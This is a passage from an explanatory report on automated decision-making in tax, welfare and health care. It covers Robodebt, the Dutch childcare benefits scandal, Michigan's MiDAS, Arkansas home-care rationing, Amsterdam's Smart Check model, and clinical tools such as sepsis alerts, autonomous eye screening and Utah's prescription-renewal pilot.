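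Three years later a group of agencies turned the principles into a guide with 120 questions for people who build such systems. John McMillan, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, explained the guide's requirements in *Automated assistance to administrative decision-making* (2007). A system should record the source of each rule, so that a policy manual does not override a statute. It should keep a record of each step in plain English and help staff give reasons. Even if the law permits a fully automated decision, the system should name an official who is ultimately responsible for it.

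McMillan knew from complaints why this mattered. Badly programmed systems had merged unrelated people's files, sent out contradictory letters and recalculated debts when somebody entered new data. If the screen showed that a person had never written in, staff often believed it. CIO Australia also reported a more basic objection from the National Welfare Rights Network, that no set of rules can cover every situation in which an official needs discretion. A narrower law can meet this objection, as better records cannot, by limiting automation to decisions that involve no discretion.

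A 2026 New Zealand law gives the Ministry of Social Development a broad power to approve an automated system "to make any decision" under the provisions that the law specifies. Parliament passed the law under urgency in May, according to 1News in *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026). Crimp, in *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions*, reported that the bill was urgent and so skipped the committee stage at which the public can comment.

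*Modernising our processes* (2026), from the ministry's benefits service, Work and Income, promises rule-based decisions without discretion or generative AI, although both headlines mention AI. It also promises that a person will carry out any review a client requests. The ministry's statement on the bill, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), lists the planned uses. Software can continue a benefit at the same rate if the client confirms that the recorded details are correct, or suspend it if the client does not reply in time. Staff must first look at certain cases, such as those of some people who have reported no changes for three years.

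A missed letter can therefore stop someone's income without an official asking why they did not reply. The ministry plans to give at least 20 working days' notice where practicable, and it expanded the safeguards in the law. The Privacy Commissioner's office supported these safeguards but remained concerned that the power was so general.

### How many tax returns does a computer settle?

In the Netherlands, a computer decided about 90 per cent of the 11 million income tax returns filed each year, according to research from 2015 and 2016 that Zouridis and colleagues describe. Employers and benefit agencies had already supplied most of the data, so many taxpayers only had to check a completed form and sign it electronically. The remaining returns went to an official after rules for detecting possible fraud flagged them.

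Germany has allowed fully automated tax assessments since 1 January 2017. Its tax offices have a legal duty to investigate the facts of each case, including those in the taxpayer's favour (Bundestag Research Services, 2026). To reconcile this duty with automation, the law lets tax authorities use a risk management system that picks out doubtful returns for an official to check. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, the authorities keep the system's technical details secret, so taxpayers cannot find out why it picked out one return and passed another. An automated assessment has the same legal force as one by an official, and the taxpayer can appeal against it in the same way, according to The Legal 500's *Germany Tax*.

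Few German returns take this route. In the state of Baden-Württemberg, computers settled 12.6 per cent of income tax cases without an official in 2022 and 15.9 per cent in 2024, seven years after the law took effect, according to the state finance ministry's *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (2025). The University of Antwerp's *State of use of AI tax systems* is therefore misleading where it describes German assessment as fully automated with machine learning since 2017. The law permits full automation but does not require it. The gap between Germany and the Netherlands may exist partly because the Netherlands has one national tax administration, while Germany's 16 states run their own tax offices.

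In August 2025 the German state of Hesse began a pilot in Kassel in which selected people receive an automatically prepared tax assessment without first filing a return. Pappelbaum (2025), in *Steuererklärung ohne eigenes Zutun*, reports that an association that helps employees with their taxes supported the idea but warned that taxpayers could lose out. A tax office can fill in a salary that an employer has reported, but it may not know about expenses the taxpayer never claimed.

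In the following German, Dutch and French examples, AI helps officials decide whom to investigate, while fixed rules still determine how much tax people owe. The University of Antwerp describes German models, some of which predict which returns are risky. The Dutch tax administration has used data analysis to look for VAT fraud, to distinguish common mistakes from possible fraud, and to let taxpayers with good records through with fewer checks. French tax officials use image recognition on aerial photographs to find undeclared swimming pools. The choice of whom to investigate still matters, because a biased model can repeatedly send officials to the same kind of household even if every tax bill is correct. Australia's government also relied mainly on simple rules in 2024, and the Attorney-General's Department gives the calculation of a payment from a formula in legislation as a typical example.

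### The measured gains

The largest reported gains come from the Australian Department of Veterans' Affairs, whose system guided staff through more than 2,000 pages of legislation and 9,700 rules. The department itself estimated that 30 per cent fewer officers decided 30 per cent more claims, which would mean about 86 per cent more claims per officer, and that decisions took 60 per cent less time. These estimates, which McMillan repeated in a speech to launch the guide, do not separate the effect of the software from that of other changes. People also still took part in the decisions, so the gains are as much evidence of what good support can do as of what automated decisions can do.

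In Baden-Württemberg, the average time to process an income tax case fell from 63 days in 2023 to 50 in 2024. The share of automatic cases rose by only three percentage points that year, which would have reduced the average by about two days even if each additional automatic case had taken no time. Automation may have helped indirectly by giving officials more time for other returns, but something else probably explains most of the improvement.

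German staffing figures also show a small effect so far. The state tax offices had the equivalent of about 98,700 working staff in 2017 and 97,350 in 2023, a fall of just over 1 per cent, according to the German Federal Government. Over the same period, staff in the states' automation departments increased by 27 per cent, from about 3,840 to 4,870. Bovens and Zouridis predicted a shift in this direction, though these departments are still small and do much besides automating decisions.

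New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development expects its automation package, which includes an earlier law, to save NZ$158 million over five years. Only about NZ$20.5 million of this would come from the 2026 law, all of it from a new process for removing children from a caregiver's benefit when they turn 18. The ministry also expects automation to reduce frontline staff's work, but does not count this as a saving from the new law.

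Automation could also increase take-up, the share of entitled people who receive a benefit. Dutch parents no longer have to find out that child benefit exists or look for the form, which should help those who would otherwise have missed out. But Zouridis and colleagues do not measure whether more families receive it as a result.

The evidence on consistency is better. Software that applies a fixed rule does not give a student less money because she can sew. Bovens and Zouridis cite research from 2000 by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that decisions followed the law much more closely when an expert system supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where the system covered only part of the decision, because officials relied on it too heavily for the rest. Bovens and Zouridis concluded that the screen-level office, where a person and a computer share the work, might be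 the worst of the three arrangements.

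## What went wrong in automated benefit decisions?

Between 2013 and 2019, benefit offices in Australia, the Netherlands and the US states of Michigan and Arkansas demanded money people did not owe or cut care they needed. Each office relied on a computer for part of the work. Different accounts blame faulty software, bad policy, the removal of staff, and a reversed burden of proof, in which citizens had to disprove a claim the office should have had to prove. The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. For example, a software test would not catch a false debt that the software calculated as its designers intended.

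### Robodebt

Australia's benefits agency, Centrelink, calculated payments each fortnight from the earnings people reported, while the tax office held annual totals. From July 2015 the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, compared the two sets of records to find past overpayments. The comparison went back as far as 2010–11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. If the records differed and nobody supplied better evidence, the department spread the annual total evenly across the fortnights.

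Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the tax year, earning nothing. She reports all this correctly. The tax office records her income for the year as A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Assume a simplified benefit of A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| Per fortnight | While working | While on benefit |
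|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | none claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none claimed | A$50 |
| Supposed overpayment | none | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment comes to A$5,850, although she received what she was entitled to. The arithmetic is correct, but averaging suits people with steady earnings all year, and many people on benefits don't have them. An expert who reported to the royal commission on the scheme pointed out in The Conversation that averaging works especially badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

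Before Robodebt, compliance officers had usually looked into a mismatch themselves, often by asking the employer for payslips. Under the scheme, Centrelink wrote to the person and asked them to check, confirm or update their income. Some had to find payslips from several years earlier, and if they could not, the averaged figure stood. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), the government then collected the money from people directly, through debt collectors, or by taking their tax refunds. The deeming provision in social security law allowed a program's output to count as the Secretary's decision, but it did not make an averaged income evidence of a debt.

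The department raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reported that it wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Wider counts of those affected reach 450,000, or more than 500,000 in the Prime Minister of Australia's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Some people went without food, and some died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

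By the end of 2016 the scheme had drawn heavy public criticism, and tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging when people appealed, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so a successful appeal cancelled only that person's debt, and the department kept using the method. The department stopped raising debts based on averages alone in November 2019, the month the government conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had taken.

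The royal commission, a public inquiry that could compel witnesses, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, had expected to find out how such an unreliable method became government policy. In the preface, she wrote that she was startled by the "myriad of other ways" in which the scheme had failed the public interest (reprinted in *Report*, Tasmanian Times, 2023).

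She referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. The commission's inspector then found that its head had not fully removed himself from that decision, according to The Conversation's *In failing to probe Robodebt, Australia's anti-corruption body fell*. The commission opened an investigation in April 2025 and published its findings in March 2026. It found that Mark Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading officials at another department in 2015 as they prepared the proposal for a cabinet committee, and that Serena Wilson had done so by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It did not refer either of them to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence. Some of what people had admitted during the investigation could not be used in a criminal court.

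The commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began and later became prime minister. In his *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), Morrison said the findings supported his evidence that averaging was a long-standing practice. If so, the error predated the automated scheme, which applied it to far more people and removed the officer who might have noticed it.

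In 2020 the government agreed to cut every debt based on averaging to zero and to refund what people had paid. It also settled a class action for A$112 million, including legal costs. That settlement came before the royal commission's evidence, so lawyers went back to court, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reported that about 125,000 people had registered for a share. The lawyers had proposed that A$71 million of this go to the company that funded the case, which would leave an average of about A$3,200 per registered person. Fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who asked for an individual assessment may have to wait until mid-2028 or later. The government settled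 without admitting liability.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, the ruinous debts came from the law and from how officials applied it. The tax administration, which pays the benefit, also used a discriminatory risk model, but the model only helped choose whom to check. Press accounts still often put an algorithm at the centre. The Rainforest Journalism Fund, for example, introduces a newspaper investigation by saying that biased algorithms had victimised innocent citizens in the hunt for benefit fraud.

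From 2013, the model gave applications a risk score, and officials manually checked the highest-scoring ones. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax administration €2.75 million over its use of nationality data. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the official who received a case was not told why the score was high, so a parent without Dutch nationality could be checked without either of them knowing why.

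Parents received the benefit in advance and had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If a family received €10,000 towards a €12,000 bill but could show that it had paid only €1,500 of its €2,000 share, the tax administration read the law as requiring it to reclaim the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019, when it ruled that the administration could take account of the circumstances and reclaim less.

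Officials also made harsh decisions themselves. In 2014 a fraud team investigated a childminding agency in Eindhoven and stopped the benefits of some 300 families who used it, without first establishing whether each family had done anything wrong. In other cases, officials labelled parents as intentional or grossly negligent, often on thin evidence, and then refused them a payment plan they could afford.

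If the office had selected families for checks at random, a parent with a missing receipt would still have owed the whole year's benefit. If it had kept the biased model but reclaimed only the unproven part of the benefit, the debts would have been much smaller, though foreign parents would still have faced more checks. It is unclear how many of the victims the model selected for review.

The families' lawyer, two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws exposed the affair over several years. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed ministers, the tax administration, parliament for passing such a strict law, and the administrative courts for upholding it. In January 2021 the cabinet resigned, and prosecutors decided not to open a criminal case against the tax administration. The government promised each recognised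 victim at least €30,000, with more for those who could show larger losses, and has since recognised roughly 40,000 parents.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In March 2011 Michigan passed a law that cut unemployment benefits from 26 weeks to 20 and set aside money for fraud-detection software, according to Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. The state was short of money, and its unemployment agency had owed the federal government US$3.8 billion the year before (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2024). The resulting system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), began operating in October 2013. According to FOX 17 (2016), a state report described it as designed to run without human intervention.

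MiDAS looked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported. One of its methods made the same mistake as Robodebt by spreading a worker's earnings for a quarter evenly over the weeks in it. According to the federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the system then sent the claimant a questionnaire and could issue a finding of fraud if no answer came within ten days. Many claimants had stopped receiving benefits long before, so they had no reason to check their online accounts. The agency demanded the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times that sum.

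There were also plain faults in the software. Records that the Detroit Free Press obtained point to a failure in importing data, so that the system often issued accusations without all the information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. The state later reviewed the fraud findings from October 2013 to September 2015. IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System* gives the results by how the agency had decided each case:

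| | Computer alone | Some human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share that were wrong | 85% | 44% |
| Wrong findings (approximate) | 34,200 | 9,900 |

The error rate was about half as high when a person had taken part. Some of that gap may come from differences between the cases, which were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and "some human involvement" could mean anything from a phone call to a glance at a screen. Experiments on reviewers are better evidence of what a human check achieves. Still, the right-hand column is enough to show that removing staff was not Michigan's only mistake, since nearly half of the accusations that employees had worked on were false.

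Press reports also give error rates of 93 and 92 per cent, which cover different sets of cases. The Associated Press (2017) reported the 93 per cent figure, which comes from an earlier, partial review of 22,427 cases that the computer had decided. The 92 per cent figure comes from appeals, where judges upheld only 8 per cent of the findings. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who do not, so this figure would overstate the error rate among all findings. An audit in April 2016 also criticised the agency's notices, and Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that inadequate notice had prevented people from appealing in time.

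The agency stopped issuing fraud findings by computer alone in September 2015, under pressure from the federal government and a lawsuit. It apologised in January 2017, the same month the state moved the agency's director to other work. Michigan refunded money to people it had wrongly accused and in 2022 agreed to pay US$20 million to settle a class action, almost nine years after MiDAS began. As of 2026, the state uses AI to process applications for food aid, which has reminded people of MiDAS, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026).

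### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas used an algorithm to ration care in ARChoices, a programme within the public health insurance scheme Medicaid. The programme pays aides to wash, dress and feed people who would otherwise qualify for a nursing home. Until the end of 2015, a nurse visited each person and decided how many hours of care to give. Younger disabled people could receive up to 56 hours a week and older people up to 48.

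From January 2016 the nurse still visited and asked more than 280 questions, but software set the hours of care. It used about 60 of the answers to sort each person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. *ARChoices*, a fact sheet by Legal Aid of Arkansas, whose lawyers sued the state, reports that the Department of Human Services reviewed the effects in May 2016 and found that the new system had cut the hours of 47 per cent of people in the programme, about 4,000 in all. The state also said that many people had gained hours, but it published no figures on the size of the gains or the cuts. The most severely disabled people who came to Legal Aid had typically lost 20 to 60 per cent of their care. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, a later account by their lawyer, reports that some had to lie in their own waste or developed bedsores because nobody was there to turn them.

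The sorting worked like a flowchart, so a small difference in one answer could send someone down another branch. For some people, scoring three instead of four on a single item meant dozens fewer hours a month. Nurses could see that the result made no sense but could not change it, and they told people that the computer had decided. The director responsible for the programme and his senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it.

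The error that most embarrassed the state came out during a federal trial in 2016. Ethel Jacobs was 90, bed-ridden and fed through a tube, and her care had fallen from 46 to 35 hours a week. Legal Aid of Arkansas (2016) reported that the algorithm's inventor, Brant Fries, worked through her assessment by hand during the trial and found that the software had put her in the wrong group. The software company had used a version that left out problems with diabetes. Fries later said that this choice was defensible and not an error. But the company had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which it admitted was its mistake. The fault changed the hours of hundreds of people, mostly downwards.

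Many people would have received less care even if the code had been correct. The algorithm ranked people by need, and the state chose how many hours each group received. The state admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it had used to set those hours. Fries says officials ignored his advice to phase in the changes and let staff adjust the results. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says the federal government approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool to allocate hours. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who led the cases, replied in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that federal rules did not require an algorithm, since before 2016 nurses had used an electronic assessment but set the hours themselves.

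People could appeal, but they did not know what they had to disprove. De Liban counted 196 appeals in one period before the federal ruling, and nine succeeded. That ruling made the state restore Jacobs's hours until it gave written reasons for the cut. In May 2018 a state judge barred the department from using the algorithm for anybody until it had properly adopted the rule behind it. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reports that he had to repeat the order a week later. Both rulings were about notice and procedure, and the remedy was hours of care, not compensation for care already lost.

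The case was about how the state had introduced the algorithm, and the judge lifted the ban after the state adopted a new rule. According to De Liban's account, the next system, in use from 2019, was simpler but classified 30 per cent of the people in the programme as ineligible for any care. Many lost their care before they could appeal. The local broadcaster KHOZ reported that one woman's care ended in March 2019, on the day the department received her appeal.

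### Software, policy, staff or burden of proof?

Faulty software explains part of what went wrong in Michigan and Arkansas, but almost nothing of what went wrong in Australia and the Netherlands. The Australian program did the averaging it was programmed to do, and the Dutch rule on reclaiming a whole year's benefit did not come from the software.

Policy explains those two cases better, and it also accounts for the low limits on care in Arkansas. It explains Michigan less well. The legislature there wanted to save money and catch fraud, but most of the people MiDAS accused had committed none, so the system did not even do what the legislature intended.

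The failures in the Netherlands and Arkansas suggest that keeping staff involved protects people only if the staff have the authority to depart from the system's result and are willing to use it. Dutch officials handled cases throughout and made many of them worse. Arkansas nurses still visited people at home, where they could see how much help was needed, but they could no longer act on what they saw.

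A reversed burden of proof best explains why the errors did so much damage for so long. An office that has to find evidence before it demands money must look into a bad average. If it can treat silence as proof, it can turn the same average into a debt, which looks like a saving in its accounts. Many people paid because they were frightened or had lost their payslips, and the office could take their payments as a sign that it had been right. The high error rates emerged only when an outsider, such as a judge or an auditor, looked at the evidence. This explanation fits Arkansas least well, because the state accused nobody there, but people still had to show that a cut was wrong without knowing how the state had calculated it.

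The original mistake, though, comes from a bad rule or a software fault, not from the reversed burden of proof. Identifying that reversal also doesn't settle how an office should check people fairly when it has good reason to look for errors.

### Amsterdam's fair model

Amsterdam's welfare department tried to solve that last problem with Smart Check, a model that would pick out applications for an investigator to examine. The model could not reject anyone, but an investigator could demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home, so a wrong selection could still burden the applicant. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of investigations, and avoid bias. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports, follows the model from its design to its failure.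 The city gave the journalists its code and ran their tests on its data, which it could not legally hand over.

Smart Check calculated a score from 15 facts about an application and flagged the application if the score was above 0.56. It did not use nationality or gender, but its designers knew that other facts could act as substitutes for them. They trained it on past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas staff flagged only about 7 per cent of people in ordinary work. The label was also partly a matter of opinion, since it recorded earlier investigators' judgments.

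Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Whether the model looked biased depended on the measure:

| First version of the model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants it flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
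| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants did worse on the fourth because a flag on a Dutch person was more likely to be mistaken. In general, no adjustment could equalise all four measures, since the model's data contained a higher share of "investigation worthy" cases among non-Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure, reasoning that it showed how the burden of needless investigations fell on each group.

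It then retrained the model, giving more weight to past cases of Western applicants who had needed investigation and of non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the opposite cases. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between parents who cared for children full-time and other applicants grew.

From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened every new application. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. Investigations increased, but the chance that one would find a problem barely changed. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which is plausible for a model trained on data in which problems were so common. The city could have reduced the number of investigations by raising the threshold, but nobody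 had a good explanation for the reversed bias.

Amsterdam shelved the model in late November 2023. Unlike the other four authorities, it had measured the errors itself and stopped within months, without waiting for a court. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register still contains the city's prediction that Smart Check would judge applications better than its staff and treat most groups more equally. Ending the pilot left the screening to those staff, who had wrongly investigated women more often than men before the model was introduced.

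## How far has health care moved from advice to autonomous decisions?

Health care has handed much less decision-making to software than tax and benefit offices have. Most clinical software still advises a doctor or nurse, as MYCIN was meant to. The clearest exception is a test for diabetic eye disease, in which software has made the diagnosis without a clinician since 2018. In 2026 the US state of Utah began testing software that may eventually renew prescriptions on its own. Insurers also use software when deciding which care to pay for, and patients and companies disagree about how much of that decision the software makes.

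### What advice achieved

Later systems, unlike MYCIN, worked inside the software hospitals already used for records and prescriptions, so a warning could appear automatically when a doctor ordered penicillin for a patient with a recorded allergy to it.

Many trials have tested such prompts, with modest results. *Computerized clinical decision support systems for acute care management*, a review of trials published up to January 2010, found that the software improved the process of care (what clinicians did, such as giving the right dose) in 22 of 35 studies. Alerts and reminders did best, succeeding in 9 of 11 studies. A companion review, *Computerized clinical decision support systems for chronic disease management*, found that the process of care improved in 25 of 48 trials, but patients benefited in only 11 of the 36 that measured this, mostly on indirect measures of health.

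Both reviews counted a trial as a success if at least half of its relevant outcomes improved by a statistically significant amount. This measure shows how often the software helped but not by how much. In a 2020 BMJ meta-analysis of 122 trials, Janice Kwan and colleagues estimated that the prompts raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by an average of 5.8 percentage points. In the most successful quarter of trials, the gain ranged from 10 to 62 points.

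The average is small partly because doctors dismiss many prompts. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. The Polish job centre clerks rarely overrode a profile, but a doctor can dismiss an alert with a click and has the professional standing to do so. Many alerts also concern risks the doctor already knows about. Doctors are therefore still deciding, but they may not be deciding well, because a doctor who dismisses forty useless warnings in a day may also dismiss an important one.

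### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, can kill within hours, so hospitals want to catch it early. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, many without first checking it on their own patients.

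In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model caught 33 per cent of these cases. It also flagged 18 per cent of all stays, and only about one flagged patient in eight had sepsis. Staff therefore had many alerts to look into and could not rely on the absence of an alert to rule out sepsis.

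Epic's first sepsis model performed inconsistently in outside tests. Researchers often summarise such a model's performance by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 at one hospital, where it was useless, to 0.83 at another, where it was fairly good.

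Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version is trained on each hospital's own patients instead of using the same fixed weights everywhere, as the first did. The second version performs better, with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. But performance still varied between institutions, and most of the old problem with alerts remained.

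A model can have a good AUC and still produce mostly false alarms, because few patients have sepsis. Suppose 7 in 100 patients have it, and a model catches 80 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of the rest. It will flag between five and six patients with sepsis and about nine without, so more than 6 in 10 alerts will be false. A nurse can check the patient before acting on an alert, but if the software ordered antibiotics by itself, most of the people it treated would not need them.

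### Advice that a clinician can check

US law draws its line between advice and medical devices partly according to whether a clinician can check the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and makers of the riskier ones must show it evidence that they are safe and effective. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some decision support software out of the definition of a device. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

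- It does not process or analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out the condition on images, and the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) gives the wording on independent review. A program that reminds a doctor of a guideline and shows the passage can meet all four conditions. A program that analyzes a photograph of the eye fails the first, however clearly it explains its results. Software that advises patients directly fails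 the third.

The FDA published its interpretation of these conditions in 2022. Critics, including the current chair of the Senate health committee, thought it added restrictions that Congress had not written. On 6 January 2026 the agency replaced it with a looser version. Under the 2022 version, the FDA generally treated software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment as a device, because it took "support" to mean offering a clinician options. The agency will now ease enforcement for some of these programs, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026).

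This change affects the clinician's role, because a doctor who receives a single option only has to approve it instead of choosing among several. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, also point out that the FDA made the changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner presented the new guidance as promoting AI innovation, though its text does not specifically mention AI.

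Nicholls's doubts about whether users can judge a program's reasoning also apply to the condition on independent review. The legal test depends on what the maker intends and what a clinician could review, not on whether a busy doctor has the time or knowledge to do it.

### Eye screening without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness. Treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms, so people with diabetes need regular checks, but many never see an eye specialist. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, later renamed LumineticsCore, to check for this damage in an ordinary doctor's office. A member of staff photographs the retinas, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or advises another test in a year. According to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, no specialist interprets the images before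 the result arrives.

The FDA based its decision on a trial of 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports that trained staff at primary care clinics operated the system. For comparison, certified photographers took wider, three-dimensional photographs and scans of the retina's layers, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded them. The comparison was demanding because the reading centre had more information than the software or a doctor with an ordinary photograph.

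| | Result | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it detected (sensitivity) | 87.2% | above 85% |
| Patients without it whom it cleared (specificity) | 90.7% | above 82.5% |
| Patients whose images it could use | 96.1% | |

About 24 per cent of participants had more than mild disease. In a thousand similar patients with usable images, the system would correctly refer about 208, refer another 71 unnecessarily, and send home 30 who needed a referral. A specialist sees everyone the system refers and can correct the 71 unnecessary referrals. Nobody re-examines the patients it sends home, so a missed case may go unnoticed until the next annual test, if the patient comes back for one. The number of missed cases is also uncertain, because the trial's confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, which includes values below the target.

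The trial measured accuracy but did not follow patients to see whether fewer lost their sight. The likely benefit depends on how many people would otherwise have had no eye test, because for them a test that finds 87 per cent of cases is a large improvement.

According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system. The manufacturer also accepts liability for the system's diagnoses by contract, which is rare. Other companies have followed, including the makers of EyeArt, which the FDA cleared in 2020. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) tested a rival, AEYE-DS, in three studies with more than 1,200 patients in all, though most of the researchers work for its maker.

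Three features make this task suitable for automation. The software answers one question from one kind of image, researchers can compare its answer with a good independent standard, and its most common positive result leads to an examination rather than directly to treatment. Few other medical decisions have all three.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Renewing a prescription requires information from many sources, even though it looks simpler than diagnosing eye disease. A patient may have started another drug, become pregnant or developed a side effect that they do not connect with the medicine.

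Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for companies that want to test AI products. In October 2025 it signed a contract with Doctronic, a company that offers medical advice through a language model and video visits with doctors. Doctronic's prescription renewal service became available in the state around the turn of the year. A patient proves their identity and location, chooses a medicine, and answers questions about side effects and changes in their health. The software checks the existing prescription and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. The service costs US$4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

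The service covers about 190 common drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances and injections, and the software is not allowed to start a new treatment or change a dose.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) shows how the state made this legally possible. The state's licensing division agreed not to act against the company for letting software authorise renewals. It gave similar protection to a doctor who serves only as "the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. The arrangement resembles the Australian deeming provision, since a prescription can carry the name of someone who never considered the case. But the protection covers only state discipline, and patients can still sue the company.

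The contract also requires monthly reports on how many requests the software accepted and refused, and how often doctors agreed with it. The company must report complaints and any harm it learns about, and must tell patients that they are dealing with AI. Either side can end the contract at any time.

In the first of the Utah pilot's three phases, a doctor must approve every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Some early coverage described the renewals as taking place without a doctor, which was the eventual plan. The first phase covers the first 250 patients according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), or the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug according to Becker's Hospital Review. Doctors would check 10 per cent of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription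 refill pilot program in Utah*. In October 2026 a doctor was still approving every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. Converted from percentages, they come to roughly this for every 100 requests:

| | Software recommended renewal | Software referred the case to a doctor |
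|---|---|---|
| Doctor agreed | 66 | 19 |
| Doctor disagreed | 6 | 9 |
| **Total** | **72** | **28** |

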